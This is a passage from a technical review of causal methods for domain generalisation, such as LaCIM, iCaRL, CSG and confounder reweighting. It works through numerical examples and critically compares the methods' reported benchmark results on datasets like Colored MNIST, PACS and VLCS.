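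With unlabelled pictures from the new environment, we can estimate the prior instead of guessing it. CSG-DA does this by fitting a new prior p̃(s, v) to the test images, with the same decoder and label predictor as for the training data. In the earlier example with clearly visible ground, shape and ground indicate the same animal in only 26% of the test photographer's pictures. Counting these pictures requires no labels. If a proportion q of the animals stand on their usual ground, then 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.26, so q is 10%, the correct value. With only 100 test pictures, the standard error of the estimate of q would be about 7 percentage points.

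In that example, the methods would have the following accuracies if they worked perfectly:

| Prior used for prediction | Pictures like the pooled training data | Pictures by the test photographer |
|---|---|---|
| Training prior (CSG) | 90% | 10% |
| No correlation between animal and ground (LaCIM's search, CSG-ind) | 80% | 80% |
| Prior fitted to the new pictures (CSG-DA) | 90% | 90% |

Liu and colleagues prove a general version of the result in the last row. If the model has separated s from v, and the new prior reproduces the distribution of test images exactly, then CSG-DA's predictions are the best possible for that environment. However, this is domain adaptation rather than domain generalisation, and each new environment requires further training because CSG-DA trains on the labelled and unlabelled images together.

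The actual gains from CSG-ind were much smaller than those in the table. In the paper's main results, it was at most 1.2 percentage points more accurate than CSG. A likely reason is that few test images were ambiguous enough for the prior to determine the answer.

### How much a wrong prior can cost

Liu and colleagues also bound the error that CSG makes when it keeps the training prior. Provided that the model has separated s from v and the noise is small,

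E‖E[y | x] − Ẽ[y | x]‖² ≤ σ⁴ · B₁⁴ · B₂² · E‖∇ log( p̃(s, v) / p(s, v) )‖²,

where the outer averages are over the new environment.

- The left-hand side is the average squared difference between CSG's prediction, E[y | x], and the best possible prediction in the new environment, Ẽ[y | x]. For class labels, both are lists of class probabilities.
- σ² is the variance of the image noise, summed over all pixels.
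- B₁ limits how much the hidden factors can change when the noise-free image changes slightly. It is large if two different animals look nearly the same.
- B₂ limits how fast the predicted label changes with s.
- The last factor, the Fisher divergence, compares the slopes of the two log-priors. It is zero if the priors are the same.

The fourth powers come from the way a prior affects an estimate. When the noise is small, the prior shifts the estimated hidden factors towards more common values by about σ²B₁² times the slope of the log-prior, so two priors with different slopes give different estimates. Multiplying the difference between the estimates by B₂ gives a difference between predictions, and squaring that gives the bound.

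For example, let x = s + noise and y = s, with a noise variance of 0.01. Suppose s has variance 1 in both environments, but its mean is 0 in training and 2 in the new environment. The slopes of the log-priors are −s and 2 − s, so the Fisher divergence is 2² = 4. With B₁ = B₂ = 1, the bound is 0.0001 × 4 = 0.0004, an error of about 0.02 in the prediction. Doubling the noise's standard deviation would multiply the bound by 16. If B₁ were 10, the bound would be 4, which is useless for a classifier because the squared difference between two lists of class probabilities cannot exceed 2.

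Liu and colleagues use the bound to argue for CSG-ind. The Fisher divergence becomes very large if the new environment contains combinations of s and v that the prior rules out, and the product p(s) p(v) rules out fewer combinations than p(s, v). But their identifiability theorem requires the training prior to allow every combination, so under that assumption neither prior rules any out. The product is also not always closer to the new prior. If the new environment resembles the training data, the divergence for the original prior is zero and CSG-ind does worse, as in the table.

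### Reweighting by the value of the confounder

All these methods need a decoder that models the whole image. Prashant and colleagues instead estimate the confounder from the input, and they allow it to affect the label directly. In their health example, the confounder c is a socio-economic factor such as poverty, and the best prediction for a patient with record x is

p(y | x) = Σ_c p(c | x) p(y | c, x).

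The method assumes that only the distribution of the latent confounder c changes between health centres. It uses a mixture of experts, in which each expert is a small network that predicts the label for one value of c, and a gate supplies the weights p(c | x) for combining the predictions. The experts share all their layers except the last. In a new environment the experts stay the same, and the method multiplies each gate weight by p_new(c) / p_train(c), then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

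To estimate p_new(c), the method applies the gate to a batch of unlabelled inputs from the new environment. Suppose the gate classifies 90% of poor patients and 20% of other patients as poor. If it classifies 48% of the patients at a new centre as poor, the true proportion q satisfies 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.48, so q is 40%. If 10% of patients at the training centre were poor and the gate gives a patient a 30% probability of being poor, reweighting raises that probability to 72%. If the risk of disease for someone with that patient's record is 50% when poor and 10% otherwise, the predicted risk rises from 22% to 39%.

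Nobody records c, so the gate has to learn it from a proxy, such as family income, or from the identity of the source when there are several. Only one source needs labels. Prashant and colleagues assume that:

- c takes a limited number of values, and every value that occurs in the new environment also occurs in the labelled training data;
- the proxy is independent of the input once c is known;
- the distributions of the proxy for different values of c are linearly independent, so the proxy has at least as many values as c;
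- for each value of c, some input makes that value at least η probable, where η is more than one half.

Under these assumptions, two models that fit the inputs and proxies equally well can differ in p(c | x) by at most a constant times (1 − η) / (2η − 1), apart from how they label the values of c. This ratio is about 0.01 for η = 0.99 but 2 for η = 0.6. Prashant and colleagues argue that η approaches 1 as the number of input features grows, if each feature adds information about c. Pixels may not meet this condition. In LaCIM's graph, the weather affects the photograph only through the animal and the ground, so extra pixels cannot give more information about the weather than the animal and the ground do.

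On synthetic data, the method reached 90% accuracy with a proxy and 81% with several sources, while no alternative exceeded 53%. On five prediction tasks from US census data, its lead over the best alternative ranged from 0.3 to 9.6 percentage points. Some alternatives, including invariant risk minimisation, had access to the true confounder during training. The largest lead was in predicting long commutes, a task that used an artificially generated proxy. None of the tests used images.

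### Averaging over other backgrounds

*Causal Transportability for Visual Recognition* (Mao, Xia and colleagues, 2022) keeps one predictor for all environments. In its graph, the image causes the label, and hidden concepts affect both. Mao, Xia and colleagues assume that a new environment may combine these concepts with different backgrounds, but that the distribution of the concepts and the way people label pictures stay the same. Prashant and colleagues assume nearly the reverse, that the distribution of the confounder changes but the way it affects the input does not.

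Mao and colleagues show that p(y | x) can change in this setting, whereas p(y | do(x)), the distribution under an intervention on the image, cannot. Images and labels alone do not determine p(y | do(x)), so they add three assumptions:

- An image consists of causal features, such as a bird's shape, and low-level features, such as patches of colour and texture. Only the low-level features share a hidden cause with the label.
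- A learned representation r of the image retains all the causal features.
- A second network, given r from one image and patches from another image x′, predicts as a human labeller would from the causal features of the first and the low-level features of the second.

The causal effect is then

p(y | do(x)) = Σᵣ p(r | x) Σₓ′ p(y | r, x′) p(x′).

The classifier keeps the object and averages its prediction over the backgrounds of other training pictures. In the cats and dogs example, a dog-like shape in the pooled data has a 97% probability of belonging to a dog on grass and 31% on snow. The average is 64% whatever the actual background, so the classifier answers "dog". This probability is too low, since 80% of dog-like shapes belong to dogs, but it leads to the same decision as using the shape alone.

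The method depends most on the third assumption, which the data do not guarantee. Mao and colleagues try to satisfy it through the design of the network. The branch for x′ receives only a bag of small patches, processed by three convolutional layers with random weights, so it can detect colour and texture more easily than shape. They expect the network to take low-level information from this branch and the rest from r. The design would be unsuitable for a task in which colour or texture determines the label. At test time, the method combines each of 10 samples of r with 256 training images, so each test image requires 2,560 evaluations of a small network but no image decoder.

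On a ten-class version of the coloured digits, the method scored 51.4% in the new environment, compared with 8.3% for empirical risk minimisation (ERM) and 29.6% for the best earlier method. Its accuracy on familiar data was 82.9%, compared with 99.5% for ERM. On Waterbirds, a data set of land and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, accuracy in the worst group rose from 52.0% to 77.9%. The same network scored 71.6% with a single sample of r and a single x′, so most of that gain did not come from the averaging.

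The averaging mattered more on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains sketches of a thousand kinds of object. With three representations learned without labels, the single-sample version did worse than ERM, and the full method did better by 1 to 2 points. Gains over ERM on sketches and on a collection of artworks and cartoons ranged from 0.4 to 8.5 points across six representations. However, RSC, a simpler method that suppresses the features a classifier relies on most, did better on the artworks and cartoons with two of the six representations. These two test sets had no separate validation images, and Mao and colleagues reported the best accuracy reached on them, so the scores are probably somewhat optimistic.

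## From a recovered causal factor to robust prediction

Suppose that training has recovered the causal factor s, and that the decoder and label predictor are correct for the training environments. The argument that the model will also predict well in a new environment needs four more premises:

1. The image mechanism p(x | s, z) and the label mechanism p(y | s) are the same in the new environment.
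2. The label depends on s alone.
3. The new environment only recombines values of s and z that occurred in training.
4. Under the shifts that actually occur, a predictor that uses only s is more accurate than one that uses everything.

If premises 1 to 3 hold, the learned relation between s and the label also holds in the new domain. A predictor based on that relation may still be less accurate than one that uses the background, so the argument also needs premise 4.

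### Do the image and label mechanisms stay the same?

A new camera can change how a scene turns into pixels. Suppose all the training cameras recorded visible light and the new one records infrared, in which fur and grass have different brightness than in visible light. Then no pair of values (s, z) that the decoder was trained on will produce the right picture. Treating the camera as part of z preserves premise 1 but violates premise 3, because z now has a value that never occurred in training. This treatment works better for a camera whose blur and brightness fall within the range of the training cameras.

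Drawings can change the image mechanism, because an artist's conventions rather than optics determine how an elephant is drawn. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, suggest that the label mechanism may change too, since an outline that works as a sketch of one thing can look like another in a photograph. One can treat the label as recording what the artist meant to draw, which makes p(y | s) the same for drawings and photographs. The image mechanism still differs unless style is part of z and the training data included drawings.

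Differing labelling rules are harder to handle, because no choice of z can compensate for a change in p(y | s). If 20% of patients fall between two hospitals' diagnostic thresholds, a classifier trained at one hospital will mislabel those patients at the other, even if it measures severity perfectly. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) gives the example of food stamps, a US benefit whose eligibility rules differ between states. Causal effects can also differ between domains. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) notes that smaller classes may improve teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less so in California.

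Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, answer that one should expect a causal mechanism to be stable only when the model includes all of the mechanism's inputs. On this view, the state's rules or the hospital's threshold are missing causes. That is correct, but it gives little practical help, because a scan from a new hospital does not reveal that hospital's threshold. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, point out that no amount of training data alone can show which relationships will hold in the new environment.

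### Does the label depend on s alone?

LaCIM's graph has no arrow from the confounder c to the label. Reddy and colleagues argue that hidden variables often affect both the input and the label, and they simulate the problem this causes. In their simulation, the outcome depends on an observed variable and on a hidden one whose average differs between environments. Within each environment, the outcome rises with the observed variable, but a line fitted to the pooled data slopes downwards, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and two other methods designed to generalise to new environments gave similar results.

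The regression estimated the slope correctly when its inputs also included summary statistics of each environment, such as the mean of the observed variable. Adding a variable correlated with the hidden one reduced the error further. In this setting, a model does better by learning how environments differ than by learning a single rule for all of them.

The evidence that such confounding is common in real data is weaker. Reddy and colleagues infer it from several kinds of distribution shift in eight tabular data sets, but some of their estimates cannot be right. For the food stamps data set, they estimate the information that the environment adds about the outcome, given the other variables, as 2.1, but a yes-or-no outcome contains at most 1 bit, or 0.69 nats. They also asked a language model, GPT-4o, to list possible confounders, which shows only that such confounders are plausible.

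Premise 2 is easier to defend for photographs of animals, because the weather cannot change the label once the animal is known. It is more doubtful for medical images, because a clinician who reads the patient's notes before recording a diagnosis uses information that may not appear in the scan.

### Does the new environment only recombine what training contained?

Photographing more dogs in the snow recombines familiar values of s and z, while photographing on a beach introduces a new value of z. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) analyses which of these cases a classifier can handle. It assumes that every value of the causal factor s occurs in some training environment, and that if two values of s could produce the same picture, both give the same label probabilities. Under these assumptions, if the training data cover every combination of s and z, a classifier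 that is optimal in every training environment is optimal everywhere.

If training covers every combination and the images are clear, empirical risk minimisation (ERM) also finds the right classifier, given unlimited data and a flexible enough network. A causal model can then help only by needing fewer examples of rare combinations, such as cows on beaches. This would be useful because data are always limited, but the theorem does not prove it. If some combinations are missing, the guarantee no longer holds and the model has to extrapolate.

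Vuong and colleagues give another sufficient condition that does not require every combination. The features must be identical for any two pictures with the same s, whatever their backgrounds. With few training environments, however, nobody can check this for backgrounds that did not occur in training.

A new value of z can also disturb the estimate of s. Suppose LaCIM searches for the hidden factors behind a picture of a dog on a beach, but its decoder can draw only grass and snow. If s affects only the pixels that show the animal, the sand adds the same error for every candidate animal, and the search still finds the dog. But if the decoder lets s influence the background slightly, a change in s that makes the animal more cat-like might also lower the squared error by 0.002 in each of 1,000 background values. With a decoder variance of 0.01, as in iCaRL, this would improve the log-likelihood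 by 2 / (2 × 0.01) = 100 nats, which could outweigh the evidence from the animal itself. The identifiability theorems do not prevent this, because they constrain the decoder only for pictures that can occur in training.

Removing everything that varies between environments can discard information the classifier needs. Vuong and colleagues prove that a classifier can be optimal in every environment only if its representation keeps all the information about the causal factor. Methods that force the features to have the same distribution in every environment can lose some of that information. In the earlier DisCoVR example, dogs make up 70% of one photographer's animals and 50% of the other's. A classifier using features with the same distribution for both photographers predicts "dog" equally often for each, so its two error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points.

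Penalising the total amount of information in the features carries a similar risk. When Vuong and colleagues raised the strength of such a penalty from 1 to 100 on PACS, accuracy on sketches fell from 82.6% to 44.1%. Their own method, which aligns only pictures with similar predicted labels, did slightly better than ERM on average across five image benchmarks.

Their theory is limited because it defines success as one classifier that is the best possible in every environment. No such classifier exists when shapes are ambiguous, as in the cats and dogs example, because relying on context works best on the training photographers' images and worst on the test photographer's. One then has to decide which environments matter most.

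### Features that only look invariant

Some features pass every test of invariance in training but turn out not to be invariant afterwards. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Fake OOD Invariance*, call this the fake invariant effect and attribute it to having fewer environments than spurious features. The earlier example, in which the sum of two spurious features stayed constant, is one case.

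Chen and colleagues describe such a feature, Φ(z), by two properties: the label is independent of the environment given s and Φ(z) together, but not given Φ(z) alone. In LaCIM's graph, the ground has both properties. Once the animal is known, neither the ground nor the photographer gives any more information about the label, so the pair "animal and ground" passes the test, as the animal alone does. The best classifier for that pair would ignore the ground, but one trained on limited data may not. Chen and colleagues show that limiting the total information in the features does not reliably exclude those like the ground, and propose training a small additional network to select the truly invariant ones.

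A model from Kostin and colleagues shows how invariance can mislead even with unlimited training data. Two causes, X₁ and X₂, determine an outcome Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise, and two effects, X₃ and X₄, each equal Y plus noise. The causes and all the noise terms have variance 1. Suppose only the average of X₁ differs between the training environments. Every set of variables that includes X₁ then looks invariant, and invariant causal prediction reports X₁, the only variable common to all of them. If the average of X₂ is higher by t in a new environment, predictions from X₁ alone have a mean squared error of 2 + t², which grows without limit as t increases.

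### Is a predictor based on s more accurate?

In the cats and dogs example, shape alone is the better predictor only when context and label agree less than 80% of the time. This is true of the test photographer's images but not of either training photographer's.

If agreement can take any value, the worst-case accuracy is 80% for the shape and 0% for the context. If a fraction r of new photographers resemble the test photographer and the rest resemble the pooled training data, the context's average accuracy is 90 − 80r per cent. This is higher than the shape's 80% when fewer than one in eight new photographers reverse the pattern. The context also has the higher worst-case accuracy if agreement never falls below 85%.

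Nastl and Hardt explain that a predictor based on all the direct causes of the target has the lowest worst-case error when interventions on the features can be arbitrarily large. Under mild interventions, other predictors can do much better. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) also supports causal prediction, showing that when confounders or effects of the label are present, empirical risk minimization (ERM) uses features that the best model for new environments leaves out.

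Nastl and Hardt tested premise 4 on 16 classification tasks, such as predicting diabetes, income or unemployment, using tables of personal information rather than images. They relied on published research to sort each task's features by their causal relation to the target. For diabetes, where the environments were racial groups, the causal features included education and past smoking. A wider "arguably causal" group added obesity and diet, among others. High blood pressure and heart disease were classed as anti-causal, meaning that they were treated as effects of diabetes. The main experiments involved about 42,000 trained models.

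In all 16 tasks, the models with every feature had the best accuracy in both familiar and new environments, within statistical error. Models restricted to the causal features did little more than predict the most common label in seven tasks. Their accuracy fell significantly further in new environments than that of the models with every feature in seven tasks, and it fell less in only one, hospital mortality, where they simply predicted the most common label. Adding anti-causal features improved accuracy in new environments in all five tasks that had them. IRM and four other causal methods never beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features in the eight tasks where a comparison was possible.

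Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of features per task, and almost none significantly beat the full set. The exceptions came from a task that involved predicting whether pupils would answer a question correctly. Those subsets all left out the skill that the question tested, which is a cause of the answer.

Reddy and colleagues used the same grouping of features and found a similar pattern. XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, averaged 69.9% accuracy in new environments with the causal features, 76.7% with the arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all of them. However, a neural network scored higher with the arguably causal features (73.8%) than with all of them (73.3%).

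Machlanski and colleagues reply that the chosen features were not stable causes. They examined three of the tasks with the largest gaps. In the income task, features labelled causal, such as race and place of birth, were among those whose relation to the label changed most between environments, while many non-causal features barely changed. On this reading, the assumptions of causal prediction did not hold in the experiment, so the results do not show that causal prediction fails when they do hold. The reply is fair, but it also implies that experts drawing on published research could not identify a stable set of features, which is a practical problem.

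To show when causal features do help, Machlanski and colleagues simulated an outcome

y = ax + k·bᵀr + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r is a list of non-causal features, and k is 1 in training. With k = 1 in the test data as well, a regression on all the features did better, but with k = −1 the regression on x alone won. If x and r are independent, a little algebra shows that the crossover is at k = 1/2, so the non-causal relationship does not have to reverse, only to lose more than half its strength. The simulation has an oddity, however. The equation has r acting on y directly, so one could equally call r a cause whose effect changes.

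*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, 2024) applies the same reasoning to benchmarks. A data set is a useful test of causal representations only if the spurious correlations reverse or weaken enough in the test environment. In such data sets, higher accuracy in the training environments does not reliably correlate with higher accuracy in the test environment.

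Nastl and Hardt's own explanation for why using all the features works is that if each environment is a reweighting of the others, with no example's weight falling to zero, the best classifier for one is the best for all. This is true if the weights depend only on the features, or if the features determine the label, but not in general. For example, the photographers' collections are reweightings of one another, since every combination of animal, shape and ground occurs in each, but the best classifier for the training photographers is right only 10% of the time for the test photographer.

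The results on tabular data apply only indirectly to images. Education and past smoking predict diabetes weakly, so a model that uses only such causes loses most of the available information. An animal's appearance nearly determines its species, so a classifier that ignores the background loses much less. Nastl and Hardt also mention promising results for causal methods on camera-trap photographs. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) proposes a causally motivated training method and reports the pattern that the worst-case argument predicts. On real-world data sets, the method's average accuracy was only competitive with other methods, but its accuracy in the worst environment was the highest.

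### How large must the shift be?

The model with two causes and two symptoms gives an exact answer for one case. Kostin and colleagues suppose that the averages of both causes rise by t in the new environment, that the symptom X₃ also shifts by t for reasons of its own, and that X₄ responds to the outcome as before. The mean squared errors of predictors trained on the old environment are then:

| Variables used | Formula | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
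|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both causes | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both causes and the stable symptom | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four variables | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |

A predictor that uses all the variables does better than one that uses only the causes until t reaches about 2.4 times the standard deviation of the noise. Adding the stable symptom to the causes halves the error, so the best stable predictor is not purely causal.

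In practice nobody knows t or which symptom is stable. Kostin and colleagues therefore assume a few labelled examples from the new environment, which makes the problem supervised domain adaptation instead of domain generalisation. Their procedure chooses the better of two predictors whose errors differ by Δ. It needs a number of labelled examples proportional to 1/Δ, subject to a minimum that grows with the number of features. They prove that with substantially fewer examples, no algorithm can reliably avoid an extra error proportional to Δ. Large shifts make Δ large, so a handful of examples is enough to reject the unstable predictors. When Δ is small, causal knowledge brings no dependable gain, but choosing the wrong predictor adds little error.

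In the simulation, four labelled examples were too few to distinguish between eight candidate predictors when the shift was of medium size, and eight examples worked much better. The theory covers linear regression, and the main experiments used sensor readings from a light tunnel and the activity of ten genes, not images. For the genes, invariant causal prediction accepted no set of features, so the procedure had to start from all 512 possible subsets.

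### Keeping only part of the prediction rule fixed

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim propose a weaker notion of invariance that allows a hidden variable u to affect both the image and the label. They split the prediction into two steps:

p(y | x) = Σᵤ p(u | x) p(y | x, u).

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim call the first factor abduction, which infers the hidden variable from the input. The second, deduction, predicts the label from the input and the hidden variable. Methods such as IRM look for features for which both factors are stable, whereas Jalaldoust and Bareinboim require only deduction to be stable.

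However, data on x and y determine only the sum. In the earlier health example, the patient's predicted risk of 22% came from a 30% chance of poverty, with a risk of 50% for the poor and 10% for others. It could equally have come from a 60% chance of poverty, with a risk of 30% for the poor and 10% for others. If the odds of poverty are six times as high at a new health centre, the patient's risk there is 39% in the first case and 28% in the second.

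Jalaldoust and Bareinboim search through the splits that fit the training data rather than trying to find the true one. They start with the features φ(x) a trained network computes for an image, and assume that abduction and deduction both depend on these features through linear scores. A "representation transplant" then changes the features linearly so that the abduction scores match those of another environment while the deduction scores stay the same. An adversary uses transplants to construct plausible new environments in which the current classifier does badly. The learner then updates the classifier to minimise its worst error over all the environments constructed so far. The adversary and learner alternate until that error stops changing.

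With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the resulting classifier has the lowest possible worst-case error over the environments that the assumptions allow. One assumption, which can only be tested with images from the new environment, is that transplanted features always correspond to images that could occur there.

On PACS and OfficeHome, another image benchmark with several visual styles, the method's average accuracy was close to that of existing methods. On the coloured digits, it scored 76% when the link between colour and label reversed in the test set, while ERM, IRM and a dozen other methods scored about 10%. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim conclude that the classifier had learned to use shape, but their plot suggests otherwise. Many versions of the classifier made errors on 35–42% of the training images but only 22–30% of the test images. A classifier that used shape alone would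 have about the same error rate on both, so these versions must have relied partly on colour in the reverse direction. That strategy is reasonable against an adversary that generates reversed environments, but it lowers accuracy wherever colour keeps its usual link to the label.

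## What the methods' own experiments found

In their developers' tests, LaCIM, iCaRL and the best version of CSG matched or beat empirical risk minimisation (ERM) on every set of test images. The lead ranged from 0 to 58 percentage points, largely because context was far more misleading in some tests than in others.

### LaCIM on animals, digits and brain scans

Sun and colleagues compared LaCIM with six other methods on three data sets and ran each method ten times. The most informative comparison is with a supervised variational autoencoder that has the same number of parameters as LaCIM but does not divide the hidden numbers into s and z.

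The cat and dog pictures come from NICO, a benchmark of photographs sorted by context. Sun and colleagues built environments with different proportions of cats on grass, cats on snow, dogs on grass and dogs on snow. They trained on either 8 or 14 of these environments, keeping the total number of pictures the same. The brain scans come from a long-running Alzheimer's study, and the task is to classify each person as healthy, mildly impaired or ill with Alzheimer's disease. The table gives the percentage accuracy in the test environment and the spread between runs.

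| Test | ERM | Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) | Autoencoder without the split | LaCIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs, 8 environments | 60.3 ± 2.8 | 61.4 ± 3.8 | 60.4 ± 2.1 | 63.2 ± 1.7 |
| Cats and dogs, 14 environments | 59.3 ± 2.1 | 62.8 ± 4.6 | 64.3 ± 1.2 | 66.4 ± 2.2 |
| Coloured digits | 91.9 ± 0.9 | 92.9 ± 1.2 | 93.6 ± 0.9 | 96.6 ± 0.3 |
| Brain scans, split by age | 62.1 ± 3.2 | 62.2 ± 2.6 | 62.7 ± 2.5 | 63.8 ± 1.1 |
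| Brain scans, split by tau level | 64.3 ± 1.0 | 65.2 ± 1.1 | 66.6 ± 0.8 | 67.3 ± 0.9 |

LaCIM had the highest accuracy in every row, but the split between s and z accounts for only 0.7 to 3.0 points. With 14 environments, LaCIM beat ERM by 7.1 points, while the autoencoder without the split beat it by 5.0. With 8 environments, the autoencoder without the split did no better than ERM, so the split mattered more.

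If the spreads are standard deviations, the gain from the split is about ten times its standard error for the digits, about three times for the cats and dogs, and less than twice for the brain scans. Even if all 317 scans had been test images, 0.7 points would amount to two scans and 1.1 points to three. Repeated training runs also don't measure how much the result depends on which people ended up in the test set.

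Sun and colleagues suggest that LaCIM did better with 14 environments because more environments make it easier to meet the diversity condition in their theorem. But that condition is about separating s from z, and the autoencoder that does not separate them improved more (3.9 points, against 3.2 for LaCIM). MMD-AAE, which pushes the features towards the same distribution in every environment, improved by 4.0. The extra environments probably also helped for another reason.

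A classifier with 66% accuracy still gets about a third of the animals wrong, while guessing between cat and dog would be right about half the time if the classes were balanced.

### Several tests called "Colored MNIST"

LaCIM scored 96.6% and iCaRL scored 68.8% on two different tests that are both called "Colored MNIST". In both tests, the classifier must decide whether a handwritten digit is low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9), and the colour agrees with the label in only 10% of the test images.

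In Sun and colleagues' version, the colour agrees with the label in 95% of the images in one training environment and 99% in the other. They mention no errors in the labels, so the shape of the digit determines the label completely. The best rule for the pooled training data is therefore to read the digit and ignore the colour, and ERM can find that rule given enough examples. Its score of 91.9% shows that it mostly did, since a classifier that used only the colour would have scored 10%. LaCIM did better here by coming closer to the right rule with the same data.

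Lu and colleagues used the version from the original IRM experiments, described earlier, which has flipped labels on a quarter of the images. As with the cats and dogs, the best rule for the pooled training data is to follow the unstable cue. Here that cue is colour, which is right 85% of the time, while shape is right 75% of the time. ERM learned almost exactly that rule, scoring 84.9% in training and 10.5% in the test. Using colour alone would give 85% and 10%.

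A third version appears in the experiments on SaCRL, the method that Behnam and Wang propose for choosing among causal structures.

| Experiment | Colour agrees with label in training | Labels flipped | ERM in the test | New method in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 95% and 99% | none mentioned | 91.9% | LaCIM, 96.6% |
| Lu and colleagues | 80% and 90% | 25% | 10.5% | iCaRL, 68.8% |
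| Behnam and Wang | 80% and 90% | none mentioned | 27.2% | SaCRL, 45.2% |

If the labels in the third version are clean, ERM should score higher on it than on Sun and colleagues' version, because the colour is misleading in 15% of the training images instead of 3%. But it scored 27.2%, probably either because Behnam and Wang did flip labels, as in the experiments they say they follow, or because 5,000 training images per environment were too few. Either way, scores from different rows are not comparable.

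### iCaRL on digits, clothes and photographs

The version with flipped labels is a severe test of whether a method can ignore colour, and iCaRL did well on it. Its accuracy was similar in training (70.6%) and in the test (68.8%), as one would expect from a classifier that ignores colour. IRM averaged 62.8%, with a standard deviation of 9.6 points over ten runs, compared with 1.5 for iCaRL. Lu and colleagues took most of the scores for the other methods from an earlier paper and followed its settings, without using test images to choose between models.

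ERM trained on grey versions of the digits scored 71.4%. Removing the colour by hand worked better than iCaRL, but it requires knowing in advance that colour is the problem.

iCaRL did better still on a matching test with pictures of clothes and shoes, scoring 73.6%, close to the 74.7% of ERM on grey images. IRM games, a variant of IRM that finds the invariant classifier through a game with one player per environment, scored 70.2%. IRM scored 55.3% and ordinary ERM 22.5%.

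For real photographs, Lu and colleagues used VLCS, a benchmark of 10,729 pictures in five classes from four older collections. They trained on three collections, tested on the fourth, and averaged the results over the four possible test collections. They chose hyperparameters by accuracy on held-out images from the training collections.

| Method | Accuracy on VLCS |
|---|---|
| ERM | 77.4 ± 0.3 |
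| IRM | 78.1 ± 0.0 |
| LaCIM | 78.4 ± 0.5 |
| DANN, which trains features that do not reveal the environment | 78.7 ± 0.3 |
| iCaRL | 81.8 ± 0.6 |

LaCIM beats ERM by only 1.0 point in this comparison, a smaller margin than in any of Sun and colleagues' own tests. The developers of a rival method ran the comparison and may have tuned LaCIM less thoroughly than their own method, just as Sun and colleagues may have tuned LaCIM's rivals less thoroughly than LaCIM.

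iCaRL's lead of 4.4 points is large compared with the spread, but its source is unclear. With 50 hidden numbers, iCaRL's theorem needs at least 101 pairs of label and environment, and five classes in three training collections supply 15. As noted earlier, the comparison also cannot isolate the effect of iCaRL's prior.

### The regression test

Every method compared on the nonlinear regression problem described earlier failed in the new environment. iCaRL had the lowest mean squared error, at 28.2, compared with 149.6 for IRM and 220.8 for ERM, but always predicting zero would have given an error of about 1.

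The errors are this large because the spurious number has noise with a standard deviation of 100 in the new environment, so even slight reliance on it adds a large error. In a linear model, an error of 28.2 corresponds to giving the spurious number a weight of 0.05, and an error of 220.8 to a weight of 0.15. iCaRL therefore relied on it less than ERM did, but still too much for its predictions to be useful.

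iCaRL showed a different weakness on two easier versions, in which the methods were given either the two hidden numbers directly or linear mixtures of them. ERM and IRM had errors of 0.00 on both, while iCaRL's errors were 1.00 and 1.01, no better than always answering zero. Lu and colleagues describe iCaRL as "only comparable with ERM and IRM" in these cases, which is too generous. Their suggested explanation is that iCaRL turns an easy linear problem into a nonlinear one. Another likely cause is that the encoder had access to the target during training, when iCaRL's error was only 0.01.

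### CSG with one training environment

Liu and colleagues trained CSG without environment labels, which makes the task harder. Few other domain generalisation methods can be used without these labels, so they compared CSG mainly with ERM and with CNBB, a causal method that does not model how images are generated. They averaged results over ten runs. The table shows results for CSG-ind, the version that removes the correlation between s and v before predicting.

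| Test environment | ERM | CNBB | CSG-ind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted digits, all centred | 42.9 ± 3.1 | 54.7 ± 3.3 | 82.6 ± 4.0 |
| Shifted digits, random positions | 47.8 ± 1.5 | 59.2 ± 2.4 | 62.3 ± 2.2 |
| ImageCLEF-DA, Caltech to Pascal | 65.5 ± 0.3 | 72.7 ± 1.1 | 74.0 ± 1.3 |
| ImageCLEF-DA, Pascal to Caltech | 91.2 ± 0.3 | 91.7 ± 0.2 | 92.7 ± 0.2 |
| ImageCLEF-DA, ImageNet to Pascal | 74.8 ± 0.3 | 75.4 ± 0.6 | 77.2 ± 0.2 |
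| ImageCLEF-DA, Pascal to ImageNet | 83.9 ± 0.1 | 88.7 ± 0.5 | 90.9 ± 0.2 |
| PACS, photographs | 97.8 ± 0.0 | 96.9 ± 0.2 | 97.8 ± 0.2 |
| PACS, art | 88.1 ± 0.1 | 73.1 ± 0.3 | 88.6 ± 0.6 |
| PACS, cartoons | 77.9 ± 1.3 | 50.2 ± 1.2 | 84.6 ± 0.8 |
| PACS, sketches | 79.1 ± 0.9 | 43.3 ± 1.2 | 81.1 ± 1.2 |

In the first test, every training image shows a 0 or a 1. Liu and colleagues moved each 0 about 5 pixels to the left and each 1 about 5 pixels to the right, with a standard deviation of 1 pixel. A classifier can tell these digits apart by position alone. ERM seems to have relied on position, because it was slightly less accurate than guessing when the digits were in the centre.

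The identifiability theorem does not explain CSG-ind's impressive 40-point lead on the centred digits. The theorem requires every combination of digit and position to occur in the data. With these shifts, only about one 0 in 3.5 million would land to the right of the centre, and MNIST has about 6,000 zeros for training. In the actual sample, a digit was a 0 exactly when it was on the left. Something else must have led the model to use the digit's shape, perhaps the need to reconstruct the image or the design of the networks.

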